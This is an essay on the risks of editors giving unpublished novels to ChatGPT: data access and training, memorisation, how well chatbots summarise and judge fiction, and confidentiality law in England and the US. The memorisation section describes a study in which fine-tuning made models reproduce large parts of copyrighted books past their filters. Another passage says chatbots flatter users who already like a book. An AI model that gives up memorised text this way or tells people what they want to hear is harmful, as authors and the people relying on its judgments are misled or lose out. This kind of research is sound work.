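OpenAI allows a limited number of its staff and outside contractors to see users' content without a court order, for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these. OpenAI says that it logs every such access and that contractors have a duty of confidentiality. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information "that you would not want reviewed or used", which surely includes a confidential manuscript.

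How often people read chats is in dispute. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. This is so far only an allegation. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that a month earlier, in another privacy suit, OpenAI argued that its terms "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. OpenAI may well be right about its terms, but the writer who submitted the manuscript never agreed to them.

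Even if the allegation is true, the odds that a contractor opened a chat containing any one novel are low. If 20 million chats were 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, there were about 4 billion in all, and ten million reviewed chats would be one in 400. The odds probably vary by book, since a novel about torture or child abuse might set off an automatic check for misuse that a gardening guide would not. A contractor who opened the chat would see one text among many, with nothing to show that three publishers were bidding for it.

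A break-in would be worse, because a thief has no duty of confidentiality. In November 2025, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, described the company as one of the most targeted organisations in the world. He said it was developing encryption that would make chats unreadable even to OpenAI, which means OpenAI could read them at the time. OpenAI acknowledges in its European privacy policy that no internet transmission is ever fully secure.

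The same is true of email, though, and a novel on submission may already be in dozens of inboxes. Uploading it to ChatGPT adds another place where it could be stolen, but probably one better defended than the average editor's laptop. The editor's own account is more likely to be the weak point. Anyone with the password could open the chat history and saved files, and a publisher's security staff would not be monitoring a personal account.

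An editor can also expose a chat by sharing it. ChatGPT lets users create a link to a conversation, which would be a convenient way to send colleagues a summary before an acquisitions meeting. On the Business plan, the link opens only for people in the same workspace. A link from a personal account doesn't have that restriction, so if a colleague forwards it to a scout or a film producer, the recipient can read the summary and possibly open the attached file.

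### How a model comes to reproduce a book

None of these risks would let a stranger get the novel by asking ChatGPT for it. That would require OpenAI to train a later model on the text, and the model to memorise it well enough to reproduce passages word for word.

In training, a computer runs a model over a text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the word that follows, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time. A novel that goes through this once has only a small effect on the weights, alongside the effects of a vast number of other texts. If the same passage turns up hundreds of times, the adjustments accumulate, and the model may be able to continue it word for word from its opening. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that memorisation increases with the size of the model and the number of copies in the training text.

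Barcott relied on a newer study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Stony Brook University, Carnegie Mellon University and Columbia Law School. It was published shortly before *The Bookseller*'s report. Barcott wrote that the researchers got chatbots to "cough up" 85% to 90% of copyrighted books "by fine-tuning their prompts". They actually fine-tuned the models, which means they trained finished models further on a chosen set of examples, changing the models' weights. Nobody can do that to ChatGPT by rewording a prompt.

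The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books by 47 contemporary authors. They trained each model on other books to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave it summaries of passages from the test books. Their main measure was the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five consecutive words, excluding phrases it could have copied from the summary.

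Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% of the average book by that measure, and never more than 26 words in a row. It wrote passages that fitted the plot but were worded differently from the book. This result is the closest to what an ordinary ChatGPT user could expect.

After fine-tuning on a different author's books, the average across the three models was 49%. For some books it reached 85% to 90%, and the longest single runs exceeded 460 words. These percentages pool many attempts at each passage. Of the words the models reproduced in this part of the experiment, 77% were in runs of five to nine words, and only 6% were in runs of 50 or more. But runs of at least 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline*, Neil Gaiman's children's novel, and 44% of *The Hunger Games*.

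Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models already contained the books. When fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, the models reproduced passages of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* about as readily as before. When fine-tuned on machine-written stories, they reproduced hardly any long passages. None of this training text contained Atwood's novel, so the fine-tuning had evidently given access to text that the models already held.

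They found the same thing in Llama 3.1, which Meta has released in two versions, one from before and one from after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions politely. The earlier version reproduced up to 92% of a book, with one run of 2,680 words. The later version reproduced between 10% and 25%, and fine-tuning raised that to between 50% and 80%. These results support Barcott's claim that a chatbot's filters don't remove what it has memorised.

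His conclusion about manuscripts doesn't follow, because all the books in the study had been published and most had been copied many times. Liu and colleagues found that the more ratings a book had on the book-review site Goodreads, the more of it the models reproduced (a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank). They also found 80 of the 81 books in at least one of two large pirated collections. A famous novel also appears online in full copies, long extracts, reviews and students' essays, and near-copies probably reinforce one another too.

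An unpublished novel uploaded to a chatbot would appear in the training text once, if at all. It could appear a handful of times if several editors on the same submission list uploaded it, or if an earlier draft had gone through the same chatbot, but that is still far less often than *The Hunger Games*. Liu and colleagues did not test unpublished manuscripts, so the risk for a text that appears once can only be inferred from what they and others found about repetition. The risk is probably very small for long passages, but nobody has shown that it is zero.

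Even if a model were trained on an uploaded manuscript, that would be hard to prove. Suppose a chatbot reproduces the first chapter of a novel in 2029, two years after publication. By then pirates may have put the book online, and reviewers will have quoted it. The author could not tell whether the model was trained on an editor's upload from 2026 or on a later copy.

### Whether prompting is publishing

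Barcott says that a model captures and stores whatever users feed it, and that whatever is in the model "can and will be extracted". In the first claim, he confuses the model with the company's servers. OpenAI does store the novel, but none of it enters the model unless the company later trains on it. In the second, he assumes that the results for widely copied books hold for any text.

An editor who uploads a novel to a chatbot gives it to a company that will store it, may let a few people look at it and, depending on the account, may use it for its own products. This is a serious thing to do with somebody else's manuscript, and may be unlawful, but it isn't publication, because it doesn't make the book available to the public. Barcott also compared it to posting whole chapters on Facebook, where other users could read them.

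He also predicted that an AI tool would one day flag authors for plagiarising their own work because an editor had given it an earlier draft. A chatbot could make that mistake if its model had memorised the draft, which is unlikely after a single upload. A plagiarism checker that keeps everything it receives in a searchable database could make it much more easily, and wouldn't need a language model to find the match.

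Barcott made a worse error in his practical advice, telling readers who wanted to stop a chatbot absorbing their material to disable its "memory feature". In ChatGPT, memory carries details from one of a user's chats into later ones, and its setting is under personalisation. The setting for training is separate, under data controls. An editor who only disabled memory would have left the novel available for training.

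Barcott puts little faith in opt-outs anyway, because technology companies have broken their promises before. He cites social networks' assurances about children's safety and the genetic-testing company 23andMe's about privacy. Authors do have to take OpenAI's word for what goes into its models. The newspapers suing the company alleged in their July motion that it had concealed for two years that it could search its training data for their articles. An agent could reasonably refuse to depend on an opt-out that nobody outside OpenAI can check. That is a reason to keep manuscripts out of ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that the ones already there are public.

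If OpenAI keeps its word, an editor can prevent strangers from getting the text from the model itself by turning off training before the upload and not rating any replies. But the server still holds a copy, which staff can open for the other three reasons, a court can demand and a thief can steal. Wise's security complaint was narrower than Barcott's and holds up better, because an editor who uploads a novel to ChatGPT gives it to an outside company, whatever the account type or settings.

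## How well a chatbot can summarise and judge a novel

Even if OpenAI kept a manuscript secure, its chatbot could still give the editor a poor account of it. Wise also complained that editors were no longer considering submissions personally. How much that harms an author depends on the quality of the chatbot's report. An editor might want a plot summary, a list of comparable books and a verdict on the book's quality. A chatbot will write all three in the same confident tone, but it draws on different material for each.

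The model draws its plot summary from the manuscript. As it writes each word, it gives some passages of the novel more weight than others, a mechanism engineers call attention. For a sentence about the heroine's arrest, most of the weight should fall on the chapter where the police arrest her. An editor who knows the novel can check the summary against it.

A chatbot can't find comps, the published books a novel resembles, in the manuscript itself. Unless it searches the web, it relies on what its model retained from reviews, blurbs and other writing about published books. Liu and colleagues found that models could reproduce more of a book the more popular it was, so a chatbot probably has the most information about famous novels and will tend to suggest them. An editor pitching a debut would usually do better with a recent novel that sold respectably than with *Gone Girl*. The model is also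 unlikely to have the sales figures, which publishers buy from specialist services. Still, comps are the easiest part of the chatbot's report to check, since anyone can look up whether the books exist, when they came out and what they are about.

A chatbot's verdict on a novel can't be checked against a fact in the same way. The model has trained on many reviews and writes what a reviewer would plausibly say about a similar text. AI companies also train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, which tends to make them agreeable. An editor who types "I loved this, help me pitch it" will probably get enthusiasm, though the chatbot will list faults in the same novel if asked what is wrong with it.

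### Fitting 90,000 words into a model

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. English prose has roughly four tokens for every three words, so a 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including the user's request and its own reply.

Most novels now fit in a chatbot's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, had nine models summarise 150 novels that averaged 147,173 tokens. The longest had 488,101, so they used only models with windows above 500,000 tokens. The 120,000-token novel would fill less than a quarter of such a window. The reply would take up almost none of it, since the summaries by OpenAI's GPT 5.4 averaged 1,187 tokens.

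Chatbots have only recently become able to take in a whole novel at once. Otmar, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics and the use of generative AI in professional editing*, asked the free version of ChatGPT to correct a story of 2,375 words. It replied that the story was too long to edit at once and asked for sections of 300 to 500 words. A 90,000-word novel would have needed 180 to 300 sections of that size.

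Some chatbots don't use the model's full window, though. They search a long attachment and pass the model only the passages that seem relevant to the question, and the reply may not reveal this. *SagaScale* (2026) compared searching with giving the model the whole text, using 12 models and questions about complete novels. The English novels averaged more than 250,000 tokens, over twice the length of the example here. Giving a model the whole text could work much better than searching, although letting the model search repeatedly removed much of the difference. Searching works well for a question such as who owns the gun, but badly for a plot summary, because "what happens in this novel?" doesn't point to any particular passage.

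Software can also work through a novel in parts. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) describes several ways to do this, including scoring every chapter and taking the average. If the first 28 chapters of a thriller scored four out of five and the last two scored one, the book would average 3.8, even though a bad solution might make a reader hate the whole book.

Another way is to update a running summary and verdict after each chapter. The model then has to select what to keep from chapter 3 before it has processed chapter 28. If the summary doesn't mention a missing key that later identifies the murderer, the model may report a plot hole that isn't there. The software can also summarise the whole book first and judge it from the summary, but a summary preserves little of the prose.

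### Tests on whole novels

Hicke and colleagues chose novels that were out of copyright and had plot summaries on Wikipedia. Each model wrote four summaries of each novel, two with the full text and two with only the title and author. Another model then matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. On four novels that people had matched by hand, it scored 80 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false matches, so the results are approximate.

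| Who or what wrote the summaries | Chapters left out | Sentences matching no chapter | Average position of the matched chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's contributors | 22% | 9% | 54% of the way through |
| GPT 5.4 | 17% | 6% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 5% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9b), a small model | 45% | 27% | 54% |
| All nine models, given the novel | 27% | 5–7% | 56–57% |
| All nine models, given only title and author | 42% | 23–24% | 53% |

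The rows for single models average all four of their summaries. GPT 5.4 still left out fewer chapters than Wikipedia's contributors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro left out about as many. GPT 5.4's summaries were a fifth longer than the human ones, which gave it more room. But Llama 4 Scout's were even longer and missed 35% of chapters, so length alone doesn't explain the differences.

The stronger models' summaries leaned towards the end of the book. The average position they covered moved only from 54% to 57% of the way through, or nine pages in a 300-page novel, but GPT 5.4 gave noticeably more sentences to the final stretch, and the tendency grew with model size. An editor relying on such a summary would learn how the story ends but less about the middle, where many novels sag.

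One possible cause is that a model's attention works less well in long texts. Hicke and colleagues tested this on four novels with the small Qwen model. In at least 86% of cases for *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the chapter that received the most attention was one that the summary sentence described. For *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, the figure was 33% or less. Attention in GPT 5.4 and Gemini may work better, but nobody outside OpenAI or Google can inspect it in this way.

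These figures measure coverage, so a sentence can be matched to chapter 12 even if it gets the chapter's events wrong. *LongNovel* (2026), a collection of texts for testing whether software can detect errors in summaries of novels, sorts the errors by kind, including wrong ages or sums of money, events in the wrong order, invented actions or thoughts, and reversed cause and effect. For example, a summary might say that a husband drinks because his wife left, when in the novel she leaves because he drinks. An editor who relied on that summary would misdescribe the plot in an acquisitions meeting.

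Tests on famous books probably also overstate how well models summarise novels. The models have almost certainly trained on these books and on articles about them, and given only a title and author they still covered 58% of the chapters. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text of 25 well-known books with summaries they wrote from memory. The full text generally gave better results, but for some books, including *Ulysses* and *Hamlet*, the summaries from memory were often better. A model has no such memory of an unpublished novel. This disadvantage may be greatest for experimental fiction such as Rebecca Watson's, which Summerhayes doubted a machine could make sense of.

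None of these studies tested comps directly, but the summaries written from memory suggest how far to trust them. Almost a quarter of the sentences in those summaries matched nothing in the book, compared with about 6% when the models had the text. Smaller models invented the most, so a leading chatbot should do better than this average. But the books were classics with their own Wikipedia articles, and a model will have been trained on far less text about a novel that sold 6,000 copies the year before last.

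Models have been worse at judging whether a whole book is coherent than at summarising it. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave models invented backstories for characters in existing novels and asked whether each was consistent with the original book. Answering usually required combining scattered details that were only indirectly relevant. The best systems of the time trailed people by more than 15%. The gap grew to over 30% when the researchers also checked the reasoning, because the systems often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. An editor faces a similar problem when deciding whether a character would do what she does in chapter 20.

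Models have improved quickly. In January 2026, *SagaScale* found that most of the 12 models it tested struggled with long novels, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. The April results for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from a different test, but they suggest that leading models could by then cover a plot about as fully as Wikipedia does. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since. An editor who uploads a conventional novel to one of them will probably get a usable summary with a few mistakes, but won't be able to locate them without reading the book.

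### Judging quality

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) tested whether a language model judges stories as people do. It used 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and 100 written by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both 115 people and Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, rated the stories from one to five on 11 qualities, such as originality and surprise. Neither was told which stories people had written.

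Llama gave the human stories an average of 4.90 for creativity, while people gave them 3.16. It gave all 100 AI stories full marks for creativity, originality, fluency, elaboration, effectiveness and value, so its scores are no help to someone choosing between them.

Llama's marks for the human stories varied more but had little to do with the human raters' marks. The researchers measured agreement with a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For creativity it was 0.23, which means that, ignoring ties, Llama and the human raters would agree on which of two stories was more creative about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For surprise it was 0.01, which is no better than chance. Llama did best on elaboration, at 0.31, probably because length and detail are easy to detect.

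The experiment may understate Llama's ability. Each story had only about two human ratings, and the average of two ratings is an unreliable measure of a story's quality, so even an excellent judge would have matched it imperfectly. Most of the raters were Italian and could choose to read in Italian, in which case they read the human-written stories in a translation by Google's Gemini. Llama 3.3 was also far from the strongest model available, and Tutone and colleagues acknowledge that leading commercial models often agree slightly better with people.

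Consistency is easier to achieve. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so an editor who asks the same question twice can get two different verdicts. *SAGE* (2026) reduced this variation by having AI evaluators of literature check their evidence and look for their own biases over several rounds before settling on an answer. The evaluators then agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. An editor who types a single question doesn't go through these rounds, and evaluators that agree can all be making the same mistake.

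In an experiment in Melbourne, Otmar and colleagues found that an early ChatGPT could barely tell one draft of a story from another. They gave it three successive drafts of a short story that one of them had written, and compared its advice with professional editors' comments. A journal editor found the first draft's quotations about drowning heavy-handed and couldn't see what decision the narrator faced. ChatGPT returned 12 suggestions, such as adding dialogue and reading the story aloud, that would suit almost any story. It gave much the same list for the last draft, which a journal had accepted and whose editor changed only a few words. When asked to revise the first draft, it replaced a hint of mystical underwater beings with a character "holding up a shiny fish". The experiment used only one story and a free program from 2023, so it is evidence only of what early chatbots could do.

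Human editors make bad judgements as well. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a 1975 experiment in which a man named Ross retyped *Steps*, the novel for which Jerzy Kosinski had won America's National Book Award, and submitted it under a false name. Houghton Mifflin rejected it, although its editors had read it "with admiration for writing and style". The paper also cites a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, in which expert raters agreed closely about the creativity of teenagers' stories and poems. Teenagers' writing probably varies far more in quality than novels an agent has already selected and edited, so editors have more room to disagree about those novels.

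How good writing seems also depends on who is reading it. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers compared short passages without knowing who wrote them. When the AI had worked from an ordinary prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers thought the AI's were better written. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier experiments with a similar split and attributes it to readers giving different weight to features such as style and structure.

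An agent who submits a novel to ten editors is counting on their tastes to differ. If each editor has an independent one in ten chance of loving it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If all ten let the same chatbot decide, and it has a one in ten chance of recommending the novel, the chance stays at about 10%. Editors would rarely defer to a chatbot so completely, but the more they rely on it, the less an author gains from a second or third round of submissions.

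### What this could mean for AI-written submissions

Llama's perfect marks for AI stories raise the possibility that a publisher screening submissions with a chatbot would let more machine-written books through. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so it seems to have favoured machine prose in general. The human raters partly agreed, scoring the AI stories slightly higher on ten of the 11 qualities, though most of those differences were small enough to be chance. On nine qualities, Llama's scores favoured the AI stories by more than the human scores did.

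The effect on a pile of submissions could be modest at first. For value, which includes literary quality, Llama gave every AI story full marks and the human stories an average of 4.65 out of 5. If the human stories that fell short lost one mark each, they made up about 35% of the human total. Suppose that 1,000 people answer an open call, 100 of them with AI-written work, and the publisher keeps only the entries with full marks. At these rates, it would keep all 100 AI-written entries and 585 of the other 900, and the AI-written share would rise from 10% to about 15%. Nobody has shown that this happens with novels or with the latest commercial chatbots, but the possibility is a reason for publishers to test their software before trusting its scores.

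Models' preference for machine prose seems to reverse when they are told who wrote a text. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) had 556 people and 13 models compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions, sometimes with false labels. The labels shifted people's preferences towards passages labelled human by 13.7 percentage points, and models' preferences by 34.3. If chatbots treat submissions the same way, an author who admits in a covering letter to using AI could be marked down, while one who says nothing benefits from the preference for machine prose. Hachette requires authors to disclose their use of AI, and would then be more likely to reject those who did so honestly.

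Authors who expect software to screen their work will tailor it to the software. *AI & the Slush Pile* (2025), a webinar BISG advertised, offered publishers and agents help with screening unsolicited manuscripts, which the trade calls the slush pile, and offered authors tips on "crafting submissions that AI systems will flag positively". The obvious method is to run a chapter through a chatbot and revise until the score goes up, which would make human writing more like the chatbot's.

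### When a chatbot's help is worth having

The case for using AI is strongest where there are far more manuscripts than people to read them. A large agency that spent ten minutes on each of 15,000 submissions a year would need 2,500 hours, more than one person's working year. If software picked out the cookery books sent to a crime list, or the poems sent to an agent who doesn't handle poetry, the agency could answer those authors in a day instead of three months. This sorting requires little literary judgement, and a person can check a sample of the rejections.

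Film companies already use AI to assess scripts. Agents and assistants at the talent agency WME sort submissions with a program called ScriptSense (RightsTech, *Hollywood Script Readers Fear AI*, 2025), and Paramount has begun testing tools to help evaluate scripts (RightsTech, *Paramount Tests AI Tools in Development as Cost Pressures Mount*, 2026). The producer Erik Barmack, who used to run international originals at Netflix, estimates that AI reports save his small company about three hours per script. In *AI Script Coverage*, he puts the total at 1,500 hours a year for ten scripts a week, or about 40 weeks of full-time work. He also runs a news site about AI in Hollywood. His estimate doesn't count any good scripts the software made him miss.

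Wise's complaint concerned manuscripts from agents, for which the case for triage is weaker. Agents have already rejected most of the manuscripts they receive and chosen the editors one by one. Those editors may still have too much to read, but the manuscripts they skip have a much better chance of being good than those from an open call.

AI summaries are easier to defend once a publisher has decided it might want a book. Jane Friedman points out that sales, marketing and publicity staff can't read every title, and she can imagine publishers reasonably wanting AI summaries for internal use. A sales director with 40 books to present next season has always relied on other people's summaries. If the editor has read the novel, she can correct the chatbot's summary in ten minutes and use the time she saves to work on the pitch. The author then loses little in quality, though Wise's objection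 about security may still apply.

An editor who hasn't read the novel can't correct the summary in ten minutes, because finding a reversed motive or an invented scene would take the six hours that the summary was supposed to save. Software can do some of the checking. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) describes a system that tests how much models recall from a novel and how faithful they are to it. The system agreed with experts more than 90% of the time. A publisher could build something similar into its own tools, but an editor using a personal account at home is unlikely to have it.

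Editors read a novel to judge its effect on readers, which even an accurate summary leaves out. An editor can learn from a summary that the narrator turns out to be the murderer, but not whether the revelation is effective. After learning the twist this way, the editor can no longer experience it as other readers would.

A summary may still help a novel that an editor would otherwise not finish. If she was about to stop at page 20, learning that the story becomes exciting in chapter 5 might persuade her to read on.

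## Confidentiality, copyright and privacy law

Suppose an agent emails a debut author's manuscript to an editor at a London publisher. Before anyone has signed a contract, the editor uploads it to a personal ChatGPT account, reads the summary and rejects the book. If the author found out, they could consider suing under English law for breach of confidence, copyright infringement or, especially if the book is a memoir, breach of data protection law.

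### Breach of confidence

The law of confidence stops people who receive a secret for one purpose from using it for another. It doesn't require a contract, so it can apply while a publisher is still considering a manuscript. The standard test comes from *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (Megarry, 1969), a High Court judgment about a moped engine. Over three months in 1967, the inventor Coco gave a manufacturer drawings and advice so that it could build his moped. The company drafted agreements, but nobody signed them. It then broke off the talks and brought out its own moped, with a piston Coco had designed.

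According to Megarry, a person suing without a contract normally has to prove that the information had "the necessary quality of confidence", that the recipient received it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it confidential, and that the recipient used it without permission, to the detriment of the person who supplied it.

An unpublished novel should pass the first part easily, since it is the product of someone's skill and is not public knowledge. *Shy Girl* would have failed, because anyone could buy the text on Amazon before Hachette took it on. A novelist who has posted three chapters online can't claim those chapters are secret, but can still make that claim for the rest of the book.

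The second part of Megarry's test is whether a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have realised that the information was given in confidence. He added that somebody who receives commercially valuable information in a business setting, for a shared aim such as a joint venture, carries a "heavy burden" if they deny that they had a duty of confidence. An editor who receives a novel from an agent is in much the same position as the moped company.

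In *De Maudsley v Palumbo* (1996), a claim for breach of confidence failed. The claimant had described his idea for a nightclub at a supper party, and the judge found it "quite impossible" to infer a duty of confidence. An author who mentions a plot to an editor over drinks could have the same difficulty. A duty is much easier to infer when an agent emails an editor's work address, and the author could also call witnesses from the trade to describe the custom of confidentiality. The High Court relied on such evidence in *Fraser v Thames Television* (1983), when it protected an idea for a television series that the claimants had explained aloud.

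The editor's best defence is that she had permission. The author sent the novel so that the publisher could decide whether to buy it, and the editor used ChatGPT to help her decide. She could add that the manuscript is already stored on the servers of the company that runs the publisher's email.

The author could reply that permission to read a novel and show it to colleagues doesn't extend to giving it to a company that may train on it and let its own staff read it. The author seems to have the better argument if the editor used a personal account with the usual settings. That argument would be much weaker for a business account whose provider promised not to train on the text or disclose it, because using ChatGPT would then be much more like using email.

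Times Higher Education reported that America's National Institutes of Health banned its grant reviewers from analysing applications with AI tools in 2023, because it could not guarantee where the data would go. Like editors, these reviewers receive unpublished work to judge. The ban also makes it harder for an editor to say that the problem had never occurred to her, and *The Bookseller*'s report and the Authors Guild's statement make it harder still.

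The person suing must also be the one to whom the editor owed the duty. The In-House Lawyer's *Whose confidential information is it anyway?* describes a judge treating this as a fourth requirement, which Megarry may have thought too obvious to mention. For a novel, that person should be the author, because the agent sent the manuscript on the author's behalf. OpenAI could also owe a duty once someone told it that it held a confidential manuscript, so an author who learned of an upload would have good reason to notify the company and ask it to delete the text.

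### What a covering note or a signed agreement adds

An agent can settle most of the argument about the second part of the test by stating in the covering email that the manuscript is confidential and for the publisher's staff only. The editor doesn't have to sign anything or reply. If the email also rules out AI tools, she can hardly claim afterwards that she thought she had permission to use them.

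Such a note could also help an author whose manuscript counts as a trade secret. *Trade Secrets 2025* (Dagg, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) explains that British regulations require that the information is not generally known in its field, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A politician's memoir might qualify if it contains a revelation that newspapers would pay for. Most first novels probably wouldn't, because their value lies more in the writing than in anything a rival could learn from them.

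With a signed confidentiality agreement, the author can sue for breach of contract without meeting the *Coco* test or proving detriment. But the case then depends on the agreement's wording. If it lets the publisher share the manuscript with "service providers", the editor will argue that OpenAI is one. Agents mostly ask for signatures on books with news value. Some editors would probably not read a debut if they had to sign an agreement first.

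### Rulings on chatbots and confidentiality

In 2025 and 2026, courts in Britain and America began to rule on whether material given to a chatbot stays confidential. The rulings below concern lawyers and people involved in lawsuits, and none concerns a publisher.

The nearest British authority is *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Lindsley, Keith and Blundell, 2026), an Upper Tribunal decision that lawyers usually call *Munir*. It concerned legal representatives who had cited cases that did not exist. One of them, Tahir Mohammed, mentioned that he had also uploaded Home Office decision letters to ChatGPT to summarise them for clients. An editor who uploads a novel to ChatGPT for a quick summary is doing much the same thing.

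The judges responded that uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" puts them "on the internet in the public domain". They said this breaches the client's confidentiality and waives legal privilege, the right not to disclose communications with one's lawyer to the other side. ChatGPT is not open source in the usual sense, because OpenAI does not publish its code. The judges presumably meant that it is open to the public. They thought "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot were safe for summarising.

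Taken literally, this remark would hurt authors, though they might welcome it. If the upload had made the novel public, the novel would no longer have the quality of confidence that the *Coco* test requires. The author might still have a claim against the editor who uploaded it, but would find it harder to stop anyone else from revealing the plot. The judges, like Barcott, also mistook an upload for publication. An editor can break a confidence by giving a novel to one company, even if it stays secret from everyone else.

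The remark carries limited weight. The barrister Peter Fields, in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, notes that nobody argued the issue before the tribunal or gave evidence on how ChatGPT works. The law firm Osborne Clarke says that the High Court is not bound by the decision and could distinguish between giving a document to an AI tool and posting it online. But the firm also sees a real risk that a court would find that confidentiality had been lost.

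The Chancellor of the High Court was similarly cautious in an April 2026 speech, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI*. The Chancellor quoted the tribunal and allowed that there might be "more to be said" about what happens to information entered into public chatbots, but told lawyers they could not assume it stayed confidential.

Fields proposes checking whether the provider reserves the right to let a human see the document. A personal ChatGPT account fails this test even with training switched off, because OpenAI's staff can still open some chats. OpenAI also keeps the conversation itself, so Fields's other question, whether someone could reconstruct a document from the numbers a model turns it into, hardly matters for ChatGPT.

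The best-known American ruling is Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out defence strategies after he learned he was under investigation. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and his lawyers argued that they were privileged.

Rakoff disagreed, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. He also found that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic stated in its privacy policy that it collected what users typed, trained on it and might disclose it to third parties. Unlike the first two reasons, this one might apply to publishing, because an author's lawyer could use it to argue that an editor who uploads a novel under similar terms has disclosed it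 to an outsider.

A publisher's lawyer could cite *Heppner* to argue that nothing given to a chatbot is confidential. The novelist can answer that Heppner gave Claude his own information and had accepted the terms himself. The novelist did not accept those terms, and an editor can't give up someone else's right.

The same difference limits the reach of *Rebecca Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, a Northern District of California case that is apparently the January 2026 ruling described by Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Trinidad accused OpenAI of stealing methods she had developed while using ChatGPT. The court held that they were not trade secrets, because she had voluntarily shared them with a company under no duty to keep them confidential. The ruling could count against an author who drafts a novel with ChatGPT, but an author who sent the manuscript only to editors, with a note asking for confidentiality,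 has a good argument that it doesn't apply.

Other American judges have been more lenient with people who use chatbots to prepare their own cases. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026), a Michigan judge held in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that a woman suing her employer had not lost protection for her legal preparations by using ChatGPT, because AI programs are "tools, not persons". That argument would be weaker for an editor, though one could make it, because the judge was applying a rule under which protection ends only if the preparations reach an opponent or are likely to. The law of confidence has no such limit, so telling anybody at all can be a breach.

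*Morgan v. V2X*, decided in Colorado in March 2026, is more useful because the judge ruled on both kinds of material. Archie Morgan, who was suing without a lawyer, could keep his own work with an AI tool private. eDiscovery Today's *Use of AI Does Not Eliminate All Expectations of Privacy, Says Court* (2026) took its title from that part of the ruling. But in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, the judge, Dominguez Braswell (2026), was strict about what Morgan could do with confidential documents he had received from V2X.

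In American lawsuits, each side has to give relevant documents to the other, and a judge can issue a protective order limiting what the recipient does with them. Like an editor with a manuscript, the recipient holds someone else's confidential material for one purpose. Under the Colorado order, neither side could put such documents into an AI tool unless the provider's contract prohibited training on them, prohibited disclosing them except to essential suppliers with similar duties, and let the user have them deleted. Akin Gump reports that the judge knew this would rule out most free and cheap tools.

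Other courts have gone further. In *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* in July 2025, a Minnesota court barred uploads of confidential data to any generative AI platform, with no exception for business accounts, according to the law firm Fredrikson. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a Kansas court banned the use of public AI tools on any document the parties exchanged, confidential or not, because it thought data used for training was "practically impossible" to get back.

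*Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a more recent ruling on what counts as handing over a document. In a trademark case between Airbnb and Alan Tillman, who was defending himself, Tillman kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own hard drive but let Codex, an AI program tied to his ChatGPT account, work on them there. He told Airbnb's lawyers that "nothing has been uploaded."

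On 2 December 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the program access to the files was the same as submitting them to it. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay what the company had spent seeking sanctions, but refused to ban him from using AI elsewhere in the case. His account was at least at the Business level, but the order had required him to certify in writing beforehand that he could delete the files from the tool, and he admitted that he could not vouch for the provider's backups.

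Wise and the Authors Guild both referred to uploading manuscripts. An editor in 2026 may not need to upload anything, because she can let an AI assistant read the folder or inbox where submissions arrive. If English judges reasoned as Wieland did, she would be as responsible as if she had uploaded every manuscript there herself.

Tillman broke a court order, and no court has issued one to editors. But these orders show how several judges thought someone careful should handle confidential material they receive, and an editor who put manuscripts into a personal ChatGPT account would have breached every one of them. The judges in *Munir* threatened to refer lawyers to their regulator, but editors have no equivalent body that could stop them working.

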